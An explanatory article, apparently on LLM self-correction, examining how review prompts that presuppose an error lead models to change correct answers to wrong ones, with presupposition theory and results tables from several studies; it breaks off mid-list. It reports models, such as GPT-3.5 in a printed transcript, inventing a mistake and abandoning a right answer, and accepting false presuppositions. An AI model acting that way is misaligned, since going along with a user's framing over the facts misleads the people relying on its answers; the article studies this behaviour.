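# Review prompts that presuppose an error, and the correct answers language models change in response

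## Asking a model to revise its own answer

Large language models sometimes give wrong answers, so people commonly ask them to check their answers and try again. Researchers call this self-correction. A *review prompt* is a request, made after a first answer, to check, criticise or revise that answer. Some review prompts ask whether the answer is right. Others ask the model to find the problems in it, and the model then often names a problem and changes its answer even when the answer was correct. Nobody can tell from a single exchange whether the model detected a fault or went along with the request.

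The appeal of self-correction comes from an analogy with people. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM), Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona describes how a person reaches a first solution, gets feedback from reflection or an outside source, and revises until the solution is right. The hope was that a model could do the same on its own.

### Answer, review, revise

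The standard procedure calls the model three times. In the first call, the model answers the question. In the second, it receives that answer with the review prompt and writes a critique. In the third, it answers the question again using the critique, and the new answer replaces the original. Some researchers combine critique and revision into one step. Others repeat the critique and revision, for a total of five calls.

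One pair of prompts for the second and third calls, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" followed by "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer", comes from Kim, Baldi and McAleer's *Language Models Can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023). They had a model carry out tasks on a computer using a scheme they called Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), in which the agent drafts a plan, criticises it and improves it before acting. Later work on web agents adopted the scheme, and *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) describes the critic's job as identifying the errors in the plan. Kim and colleagues also reported gains from the prompts on arithmetic and common-sense questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues reused the pair in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), with added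 instructions about answer format, to find out where those gains came from.

Huang and colleagues printed a transcript in which GPT-3.5 changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The question was how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 first answered $75, which is correct. When asked to find problems with its answer, it wrote that there was a mistake, noted that four yogurts last two days, and again calculated a cost of $2.50 a day. It then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and revised its answer to $37.50. In another transcript, about flocks of sheep, the model began its review by apologizing for a mistake, then repeated the same steps and reached the same correct total of 260.

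### Outside evidence, or none

A model revising its answer may have new information from outside, such as a web search result, a calculator's output, or the error message from running its program against tests. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, calls this kind of feedback extrinsic, and calls feedback intrinsic when it rests only on what the model already knows. Huang and colleagues named revision without any outside help *intrinsic self-correction*. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues examined the two settings separately in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), and found that external tools typically helped. Kamoi told Communications of the ACM that a model must detect an error before it can correct one, and that detection is the bottleneck.

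When a model reviews its answer without outside evidence, the only new material in the conversation is the review prompt and whatever the model writes in response. Huang and colleagues ask why, if a model can correct its reasoning, it does not give the correct answer in the first place.

Intrinsic review can work because some answers are easier to check than to find. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values is hard, but checking a proposed set is mechanical. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after one revision, and it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. On harder reasoning benchmarks with less to check against, the models gained less and lost more correct answers.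 How well intrinsic review works depends on whether the model can run a real check using the materials it has.

A review prompt can improve an answer by supplying an instruction that the first prompt left out. In their work on a method called Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had models write sentences containing 20 to 30 given concepts, asked which concepts were missing, and then asked for a revision. Coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt had never clearly asked for *all* the concepts. When they added that instruction, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% at the first attempt, and the same review procedure then lowered coverage to 75.1%. At least part of the earlier gain therefore came from telling the model about this requirement only at the review stage.

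### What happened without the answer key

Kim and colleagues had reported improvements of about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on everyday matters. But their loop used the correct answers, or "oracle labels", to decide when to stop, so the model revised an answer only if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with the labels, then removed them so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They also tested the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, without giving it any documents to consult.

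The table below gives accuracy in per cent. The answer-key column shows results for the loop that stops when the answer is correct or after two rounds. Huang and colleagues ran this loop only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | With answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
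| | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

The improvement with the answer key is less impressive than it looks, because a procedure that revises only wrong answers cannot lower accuracy. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. Someone who knew the first choice was wrong and guessed at random among the untried options for two rounds would find the right one half the time. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached with its critiques.

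The drops in accuracy without the answer key differ greatly in size and in the number of questions behind them. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and after one review it had about 460 fewer correct answers on CommonSenseQA, out of 1,221 questions. The other models answered samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so GPT-4-Turbo's final drop on CommonSenseQA, from 84% to 83%, is a loss of two questions. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also received a different review prompt by default, which allowed that the answer might be correct. No wording that Huang and colleagues tried on those two models raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

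Huang and colleagues offered two explanations. The main one is that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. The other, which they offered as a conjecture, is that a review prompt adds text that can pull the model away from what was already its best response to the question. On CommonSenseQA, for example, the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and the request for a review "might bias the model to choose another option". Testing this conjecture requires experiments that vary the prompt and hold the first answers fixed. All four models are now old, and the "Yet" in the paper's title limits its claim to models of that time.

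### Counting what a revision does

Comparing accuracy before and after revision can hide how many answers changed, because a model may correct some answers and make others wrong. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its initial answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds of revision, so it changed about a quarter of its answers, but its accuracy moved by only 1.2 points.

Every question that goes through a review has one of four outcomes. A correct answer can stay correct, or it can become wrong, which is a *harmful flip*. A wrong answer can become correct, which is a *helpful flip*, or it can stay wrong, possibly by way of a different wrong answer. Two rates summarise the flips. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, defines them this way:

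- The *harm rate* is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of answers that were correct to begin with.
- The *recovery rate* is the number of helpful flips divided by the number of answers that were wrong to begin with.

The denominators need watching, since many papers give flips as a share of all questions, and those figures are always smaller.

The link to accuracy takes a few lines. Let there be N questions, let a be the share that the model gets right at first, and write h for the harm rate and r for the recovery rate. Before the review, aN answers are right and (1 − a)N are wrong. The review spoils h × aN of the right ones and repairs r × (1 − a)N of the wrong ones. The number right afterwards is therefore aN − h × aN + r × (1 − a)N. Divide by N, subtract the initial accuracy a, and what remains is

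**change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h**

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a review corrects 45% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Accuracy does not change, because 45% of 100 and 5% of 900 are both 45. If the model had started with 500 right, the same rates would have corrected 225 answers and spoiled 25, raising accuracy by 20 percentage points. If a is the model's initial accuracy and r is the fraction of wrong answers the review corrects, the review breaks even when it spoils a fraction r × (1 − a)/a of the right answers. That fraction is r/9 at 90% initial accuracy and r/99 at 99%.

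The identity also gives a minimum harm rate for papers that report only accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell 37.7 points from 75.8% after one review. If the review repaired no wrong answers, the harm rate was 37.7/75.8, or just under 50%, and any repairs would make it higher.

Recent results illustrate this arithmetic on newer models. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on GSM8K, the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ, and a test of causal inference. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. The table compares two of Zhang's runs with two by Stav and colleagues on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark. The rates for the BBEH runs are calculated from the published shares.

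| Model and task | Source | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | Stav and colleagues | 84.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | −0.5 |

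The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it had many more right answers to lose. The smaller model's gain is somewhat suspect. Its initial score of 17.4% is very low for GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in 2023, and a weak first attempt makes the second look better, as the concept-coverage case showed. Zhang had full paired records for only two runs, neither with a Llama model, so these two rows rest on summary counts.

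Overall accuracy hid the effects of review most for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its score on BBEH changed by half a point, but 26% of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Review made more than a third of its originally correct answers wrong.

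## What it means for a prompt to presuppose an error

The request "find the errors in your answer" does not state that the answer is wrong, but it makes little sense otherwise, whereas "are there any errors in your answer?" leaves the matter open. Linguists call what a speaker takes for granted in this way a *presupposition*. An *error-presupposing prompt* is a review prompt whose wording takes for granted that the answer contains a mistake. Huang and colleagues' conjecture that the review prompt itself can bias a model is most plausible for such prompts. Many review prompts are harder to classify than these two, but linguistics has tests that help.

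### The negation test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts." Anyone who says this sincerely claims that the knave broke the law, and takes for granted that there is a knave and that there were tarts. If they instead say "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts," they no longer claim that the knave broke the law, but they still take the knave and the tarts for granted. The same is true if they turn the sentence into a question or put "maybe" in front of it. Linguists therefore use negation as a standard test for presupposition. If a sentence and its denial both imply something, the sentence presupposes it.

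Linguists use the term *triggers* for words and constructions that regularly carry presuppositions. "Stop" is a trigger because saying that China has stopped stockpiling metals implies that China used to stockpile them. "The" followed by a description is another because it implies that the thing described exists.

An instruction is neither true nor false, so the test applies instead to a report of what the model did. "The model found the errors in its answer" and "the model did not find the errors in its answer" both imply that there were errors. "The model checked whether its answer contained errors" does not imply this, and neither does its denial. So "find the errors" presupposes errors, while "are there any errors?" does not.

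The best-known review prompt falls between these two. Kim, Baldi and McAleer wrote "find problems with your answer", without "the". One would say "The model did not find problems with its answer" of a correct answer, so the prompt fails the strict test. Yet a model can follow this instruction only if its answer has problems, whereas it could follow an instruction to *look for* problems even if its answer were perfect.

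A broader notion of presupposition covers this case. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that the study of presupposition should focus first on what speakers presuppose, and only second on words and sentences. On his account, a presupposition is something a speaker would normally expect both parties to treat as settled, and a person who tells a model to find problems normally expects that there are some. This suggests a practical test for review prompts. A prompt presupposes an error if the model could not do everything the prompt asks when the model's answer contains no mistake.

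### Hearers who go along

Speakers often presuppose things that their hearers have not yet accepted, and the hearers usually let it pass. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) wrote that when someone says a thing that requires a missing presupposition, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence". For example, a person who hears that all Fred's children are asleep, and who did not know that Fred had children, adds the children to what the two of them take as given. Lewis called this the rule of *accommodation* and contrasted it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and does not turn three balls into four. Accommodation happens within limits, and only if nobody objects.

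A model told to find the errors in a correct answer can object that there are none. If it doesn't object, it has accepted that errors exist and must then name one. By contrast, a hearer who accepts that Fred has children, as the phrase "Fred's children" presupposes, doesn't have to do anything further. The GPT-3.5 transcript about the price of yogurt fits the pattern, since the model announced a mistake before it had made one, but a single transcript can't show why.

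People accommodate a presupposition more readily when the new information is plausible. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example that a hearer will more easily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than "I have to take my penguin to the vet". A mistake in a language model's answer is plausible, as owning a dog is, because models make mistakes and some people who ask a model to find one have already spotted it.

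Psychologists measured the effect of such wording on people half a century ago. Loftus (1975) describes an experiment in which she and Guido Zanni showed 100 students a short film of a multiple-car accident, then gave them a 22-item questionnaire. Six of the questions tested the wording, three about things that had appeared in the film and three about things that had not. Half the students read questions of the form "Did you see a broken headlight?", and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" When the item had not been in the film, students falsely answered yes to 15% of the "the" questions and 7% of the "a" questions. Students who read "the" also answered "I don't know" less often.

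The wording doubled the rate of false reports, but most students still did not make one. They also had only their memory of the film. A model reviewing its own answer can reread the question and its full answer, so it is better placed to check. However, the students could say that they did not know, and "find the problems" does not obviously allow that reply.

Sieker and colleagues tested whether language models accept false presuppositions in ordinary questions. They wrote 1,104 German prompts that each falsely presupposed that a politician had been active at another party's conference. For example, they asked whether the audience did not applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the conference of the rival Christian Democrats. They gave each model every prompt three times, and seven annotators judged whether the replies rejected or accepted the false assumption.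 GPT-4o rejected it in 84.1% of replies and accepted it in 10.0%. Llama-3-8B rejected it in 15.6% and accepted it in 50.0%, and Mistral-7B accepted it in 91.5%. The remaining replies were too vague or irrelevant to count as either.

The scenarios were deliberately implausible, so that anyone would be expected to reject them. Models may therefore be more likely to accept an ordinary presupposition, such as that an answer contains an error. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are small, and all three models date from 2024. Evidence on later models is less direct. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that leading models corrected false presuppositions in questions about cancer less than half the time. Linguists have begun to treat such failures as accommodation in Lewis's sense, and *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng,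 Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses the idea to explain why models do not challenge harmful beliefs.

### A scale of review prompts

Review prompts differ in how strongly their wording implies that the answer is wrong. *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) collects nine prompts from five papers, whose lead authors were Zhibin Gou, Jie Huang, Yanhong Li, Kaya Stechly and Wenqi Zhang. The table orders eight of these prompts and one by Kim, Baldi and McAleer, from wording that treats the answer as right to wording that states it is wrong.

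| Example | Position on the answer | Published prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Verify that it is correct." | Takes it to be right | None of the nine |
| "Check whether it is correct or not." | Open; mentions correctness | Stechly: "check if this coloring is correct"; Wenqi Zhang: "correct or not", "for correctness" |
| "Look for any errors." | Open; asks only for faults | Wenqi Zhang: "for any errors" (two prompts), "if you feel something is not appropriate"; Huang: "report any serious problems you find" |
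| "Find the problems." | Takes it to be wrong | Gou: "What's the problem with the above answer?"; Kim, Baldi and McAleer: "find problems with your answer" |
| "The answer is wrong. Fix it." | States that it is wrong | None of the nine |

Liu and colleagues remark that most of the published prompts explicitly ask the model to look for mistakes. That is fair, but only Gou's prompt presupposes one. The list also leaves out the pair by Kim, Baldi and McAleer and includes only five of the ten wordings that Wenqi Zhang and colleagues used.

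Some of the open prompts contain wording that would presuppose an error if it stood alone. One of Wenqi Zhang's prompts ends "If there are any errors, please point them out." On its own, "please point them out" would presuppose errors, but the "if" clause makes them hypothetical. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who says "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" has not committed themselves to there being a knave. Stechly's prompt, which concerns colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, goes further and prescribes a reply for each outcome. The model is to answer only "Verifier confirmed success" if the colouring is right, and to name the linked points that clash if it is wrong.

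"Verify that it is correct" presupposes that the answer is right, the opposite of what "find problems" presupposes. A model can't carry out this instruction if the answer is wrong. Prompts that favour the existing answer in this way are *keep-leaning prompts*. None of the nine prompts is keep-leaning, so Liu and colleagues had to write their own ("Verify that the response below is correct") to compare with Gou's.

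The scale ranks wordings by what they commit the writer to, not by their effects. Sieker and colleagues cite research on people in which presuppositions often persuaded better than direct assertions, apparently because people process them faster and less critically. The same could plausibly happen in review, because a model can reply to the claim "The answer is wrong" by saying that the answer is right, but to resist "find the problems" it has to turn down the task. The bluntest prompt in the table might therefore cause fewer changes than the one above it.

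### Borderline wordings

The prompt that appears under Huang's name does not presuppose an error. It opens with "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect" and then asks for a report of serious problems, so a model that finds none can comply by reporting nothing. The prompt is still lopsided, because it specifies what to report if the answer is wrong but not what to do if the answer is right. The word "serious" counters this imbalance by giving the model a reason to pass over trivial complaints.

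Li's prompt, "Please review and critique your previous response", is missing from the table because where it belongs depends on what "critique" means. If it means a considered assessment, one can critique an essay and conclude that it is excellent. In everyday use the word suggests fault-finding, so a critique that finds no fault can look like a failure to do the job. The negation test classes the prompt as open, since a model that did not critique its answer may have had a good answer or a bad one. Liu and colleagues evidently took the word in its everyday sense, since they listed the prompt among those that steer a model towards mistakes and wrote a milder version that replaces "critique" with "appraise".

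Liu and colleagues also wrote prompts that assign the model a role. One describes it as "an advanced reasoning agent that can identify mistakes in multiple choice answers" and asks it to "check if the answer is wrong". The role describes an ability and does not presuppose a mistake in this particular answer, just as saying that a doctor can identify cancer does not imply that the next patient has it. The counterpart prompt describes an agent that can verify correctness and asks it to "verify if the answer is correct". The two questions are logically the same, since a yes to one is a no to the other. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call both prompts biased, in opposite directions, and the model's answers changed at very different rates under the two.

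A procedure can presuppose an error even when its review prompt does not. Suppose that a program asks a model to check whether its answer is correct, and the model replies that it is. If the program always responds with "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer", the definite description "the problems you found" refers to nothing, and "improve" adds the assumption that the answer could be better. Classifying an experiment by its wording therefore requires reading the revision prompt as well as the review prompt.

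Yun and colleagues used a similar device in medical conversations of four messages, which they wrote in advance. In the last message of the negative version, the user thanks the model and says the patient will avoid the treatment "as you discouraged it", whatever the model advised. They found that framing affected the model's conclusions more in these conversations than in single questions. The messages also put pressure on the model in other ways, such as by citing friends and online testimonials, so the result does not isolate the effect of attributing to the model something it never said.

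A prompt that only asks the model to answer again does not presuppose an error. "Again" presupposes that the model has already answered, which is true. A repeated question can still make the hearer wonder why anyone would ask twice if the first answer had been satisfactory. Linguists call this kind of inference a *conversational implicature*. Speakers can withdraw an implicature without contradicting themselves, but they cannot do this with a presupposition. For example, "Please answer again, though I have no reason to think you were wrong" is a reasonable request, whereas "Find the errors in your answer, which has no errors" contradicts itself. Asking again can therefore suggest doubt without presupposing a mistake, but the suggestion is weak because there are other reasons to ask twice, such as checking whether the answer is stable.

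### Leaning without presupposing

There is evidence that a question's wording can change a model's answer even when it presupposes nothing. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) gave nine open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, short case descriptions from law, finance and medicine, each with four possible labels. The neutral question listed all four labels, while the other questions each named one, along the lines of "Is this a consumer question?" By the negation test, these questions do not presuppose an answer, and a plain "no" is a complete reply, although the paper describes them as presupposing one.

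The models got 55–62% right with the neutral question, 70–90% when the question named the correct label, and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. Two models, Mistral 24B and Phi-4, scored one or two percentage points higher with a wrong label than with the neutral question.

These averages understate the effect of the question itself, because they combine three designs. In one, the only hint was a label named in the question. In another, the question was neutral but came with a reason that pointed towards a particular label, and the third used both hints. When the question alone named a wrong label, accuracy ranged from 27.5% for Mistral 7B, barely better than guessing among four options, to 61.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. When a misleading reason accompanied a neutral question, the models scored 67–85%, which is oddly higher than they scored with no reason. The loss of accuracy came from naming the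 wrong label in the question, and it was smaller for the larger models in each family.

A yes-or-no version of the test is more directly relevant to review prompts. Most models did better on questions whose correct answer was yes than on those whose correct answer was no. A model with that tendency would be inclined to say yes whether it was asked if its answer was wrong or if its answer was correct. However, the models had to answer in a few words without reasoning first, whereas most review prompts invite reasoning.

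Yun and colleagues let models explain their answers and still found an effect, though a much smaller one. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments tested. Some questions were positive ("Does X work for Y?") and some negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). They used another model to classify the direction of the evidence as described in each reply. Two replies to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, while replies to a positive question and its negative counterpart agreed 72.0% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred even when the wording stayed the same, and reversing the question added about four percentage points.

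## Experiments that change only the review prompt

In 2024, two groups tested the effect of a review prompt's wording by giving the same models the same questions with different prompts. Fengyuan Liu and colleagues did so in the paper that collected the published prompts discussed above. Dancheng Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues did so in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*.

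Both groups found that most models lost accuracy when prompted to look for faults. Fengyuan Liu and colleagues concluded that models can't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, while Dancheng Liu and colleagues concluded that models can correct themselves if the prompt is fair.

### Four pairs of prompts

Fengyuan Liu and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 random questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. The model saw four worked examples and reasoned step by step before it answered. For each prompt, they sampled seven lines of reasoning and took the most common answer, which reduces randomness. The model's first answers were correct on 64.4% of the questions.

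They then took four review prompts from the literature that mention a fault in some way, and wrote a milder version of each. After the opening instruction, all eight prompts had the same text, which included the question and the model's answer and reasoning, and asked the model to explain its rationale and finish with an answer letter. The model therefore reviewed and revised in one step, with no later instruction to improve anything.

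The table shows accuracy after review and the harm rate, both in per cent. Fengyuan Liu and colleagues call the harm rate the false positive rate.

| Wording that mentions a fault | Accuracy | Harm rate | Milder partner | Accuracy | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the problem with the response below?" | 57.8 | 18.9 | "Verify that the response below is correct." | 63.5 | 7.6 |
| "Do you think the previous response is wrong or not" | 47.4 | 40.4 | "Do you think the previous response is correct or not" | 53.6 | 29.8 |
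| "Please review and critique your previous response." | 55.6 | 23.4 | "Please review and appraise your previous response." | 57.5 | 21.3 |
| Examine the responses "to identify any errors" and give feedback | 53.2 | 32.5 | Examine the responses and give feedback | 54.3 | 27.3 |

All eight prompts lowered accuracy, by 0.9 to 17.0 points. Within each pair, the wording that mentions a fault gave lower accuracy and more harm. The gap between "critique" and "appraise" is only about 14 of the 644 initially correct answers, so it could be due to chance. The gap between "What's the problem" and "Verify that" is about 73 answers.

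Fengyuan Liu and colleagues also report a strong negative correlation between harm rate and final accuracy across the eight prompts. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because every harmful flip lowers final accuracy.

### The most harmful wording presupposes nothing

Presupposing an error does not appear to be the main cause of harmful flips. "What's the problem with the response below?" is the only one of the eight prompts that takes a mistake for granted, and it had the second-lowest harm rate. The highest rate, 40.4%, came from asking whether the response was "wrong or not", which leaves the matter open. The request to examine the responses and give feedback, which mentions neither errors nor correctness, also had a higher harm rate than "What's the problem".

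Which prompt produced the 40.4% is uncertain. Two of the pairs come from Wenqi Zhang's group, and the published results are labeled only with the group's name, so matching the figure to a prompt depends on the order in which the prompts are listed. If the order were reversed, the figure would belong to the request "to identify any errors". That wording doesn't presuppose an error either, so the figure would still be a problem for the presupposition account.

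The wordings in the experiment also differ slightly from the published ones. The closest prompt that Fengyuan Liu and colleagues list from Wenqi Zhang's group asks whether the response is "correct or not" and, if not, where it is wrong. Liu's group reversed this to ask whether it is "wrong or not", so the highest harm rate in the experiment was not measured with the published prompt.

These results support the claim that if two prompts are otherwise alike, the one that mentions a fault leads the model to change more correct answers to wrong ones. At least for this model, though, the harm does not always rise with how firmly a prompt takes an error for granted. The presupposition may still add to the harm, because the pair that changes it shows the largest gap in both points and ratio. "What's the problem" had two and a half times the harm rate of its partner, while no other pair had a ratio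 above 1.4.

However, "Verify that the response below is correct" encourages the model to keep its answer, while the error-presupposing prompt in that pair pushes it to change. Without an open version of the same sentence, the experiment can't show how much each prompt contributes to the gap.

Something other than fault words must explain the large differences between pairs. It could be a tendency to say yes, which the framing tests by Kim, Bean and colleagues suggested. That could explain why "wrong or not" did more harm than "correct or not", but not why models still changed almost 30% of the right answers after "correct or not". The first pair also refers to "the response below", whereas the other three refer to a "previous response". Nobody has tested whether that difference matters.

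### Checking for mistakes or for correctness

In a further experiment, Fengyuan Liu and colleagues compared the two role prompts described earlier, one for identifying mistakes and one for verifying correctness. They ran both on MMLU, GSM8K and CommonSenseQA with the same Llama-3 model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | First answer | "Check if the answer is wrong" | "Verify if the answer is correct" |
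|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.1 | 59.9 | 65.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 64.3 | 82.6 |
| CommonSenseQA | 76.1 | 71.1 | 76.2 |

Asking the model to look for mistakes lowered its accuracy by 4 to 18 points. Asking it to verify correctness raised accuracy by less than a point on each benchmark, and the gains on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA come to about one question each. With that prompt, the model left most answers unchanged, including at least 95% of the wrong ones. Combining the two prompts in various ways raised accuracy by about a point at best.

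On MMLU, one model had a harm rate of 0.3% when asked to "verify if the answer is correct" and 29.8% when asked "Do you think the previous response is correct or not". Both prompts ask whether the answer is correct, but they differ in the role they give the model, in the instruction to think step by step, and in what they ask for afterwards. One or more of these differences changed the harm rate about a hundredfold, far more than replacing "correct" with "wrong" did in the paired prompts. A harm rate measured for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the harm rate of another, even if the two seem to mean the same thing.

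### A rewritten paper with a weaker conclusion

Fengyuan Liu's group later rewrote the paper around new models and new prompts. The new version, *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024), reports tests of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, GSM8K and 1,273 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. It cites work from 2025, so it is more recent than its date suggests. Each model produced one set of first answers from a plain prompt and another from a prompt that told it to reason step by step. The group ran the main experiments three times and reported averages with standard deviations.

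Three of the new review prompts ask "Is your previous response correct?", "Is your previous response wrong?" and "Is your previous response correct or wrong?". Each also asks for a one-word reply followed by a final answer. None presupposes an error, so they test the effect of naming one outcome or the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the first answers came from the plain prompt.

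| Benchmark | Model | First answer | "Correct?" | "Wrong?" | "Correct or wrong?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | GPT-4o-mini | 62.1 | 55.1 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.6 | 51.2 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 36.1 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.4 | 74.1 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 40.0 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 34.7 |

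For MMLU and GSM8K, the group also used versions of the three prompts that ask for a brief explanation. Across models, benchmarks and kinds of first answer, this makes 30 comparisons between "correct" and "wrong", and accuracy was lower with "wrong" in 27, higher in two and equal in one. Many of the gaps are small, but their direction agrees with the earlier experiment and extends its finding to two larger commercial models. Naming both outcomes was not a reliable compromise, since accuracy was between the other two in 14 of the 30 comparisons and below both in nine.

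How the first answer was produced often mattered more than the review prompt. When GPT-4o-mini had reasoned step by step on the medical questions, it scored 65.5% at first and between 65.5% and 65.7% after each of the three one-word reviews. On MMLU, its first score was 79.9%, and the one-word reviews also changed it by no more than 0.2 points. When the prompts asked for an explanation, its MMLU score fell to 76.3% with "correct" and 72.2% with "wrong". Having to explain seems to have made this model more likely to abandon a right answer.

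The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Gemini's step-by-step answers scored 93.1%, and the one-word reviews cut this to 63.6% with "correct", 26.6% with "wrong" and 18.0% with both. Gemini had scored only 37.3% when it answered these problems without written steps, and the one-word prompts did not let it work through them again, so it may have guessed new totals instead of copying the old ones. When a different prompt offered a numbered choice between changing the answer and keeping it, GPT-4o-mini fell from 92.0% to 50.5% while Gemini stayed at 92.7%. Some of GPT-4o-mini's replies may have given the option's number instead of the answer. Losses this large are probably due more to the reply format than to any suggestion that the answer was wrong.

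The most telling result for the presupposition account comes from a prompt that tells the model to "critically evaluate" its response, identify potential errors or uncertainties, and revise if needed. On MMLU, when the models first answered without step-by-step reasoning, this was the best of nine review prompts for GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.3%, and the worst for Gemini, whose accuracy fell from 77.4% to 59.7%. On GSM8K, the same prompt raised Gemini's accuracy from 37.3% to 88.1%, apparently because it gave the model a chance to write out the steps it had skipped. Gemini did better still when it reasoned step by step in its first answer.

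The group changed its conclusion accordingly. In the first version, it claimed to be the first to show conclusively that prompting models to identify mistakes lowers their accuracy. In the rewritten paper, it concludes that results depend on the wording of both the first prompt and the review prompt, and that the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. It also shifts the emphasis to other uses of review, such as catching unsafe translations, where it found clear gains.

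Naming a fault in the prompt doesn't make every model more likely to find it. In one experiment, models read descriptions of people at work, half of which used gendered pronouns needlessly. One prompt asked whether each description was "gender biased", and another asked whether it was "gender unbiased". GPT-4o-mini flagged 77.0% of the biased texts when the prompt used "biased" and 46.6% when it used "unbiased", while Gemini flagged 24.7% and 44.2% respectively.

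The rewritten paper also adds a prompt by Renze and Guven, "Reflect on your incorrect solution", to its list of published prompts. This prompt clearly presupposes a mistake, since "your incorrect solution" refers to nothing if the solution is correct. Neither version of the paper measured the prompt's effect.

### Three sets of prompts on more models

Dancheng Liu and colleagues compared whole procedures, each with a review prompt and a revision prompt. They kept the first prompt the same and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Their three sets were:

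- **"Find problems"**, the pair that Huang and colleagues took from Kim, Baldi and McAleer.
- **"Is it correct?"**, which asks whether the question and answer pair is correct and, if the model thinks it isn't, where the logic goes wrong. The revision prompt says "Based on the responses above, answer the original question."
- **"Verify whether"**, which asks the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question" and to justify its view. The revision prompt is the same as in the "Is it correct?" set.

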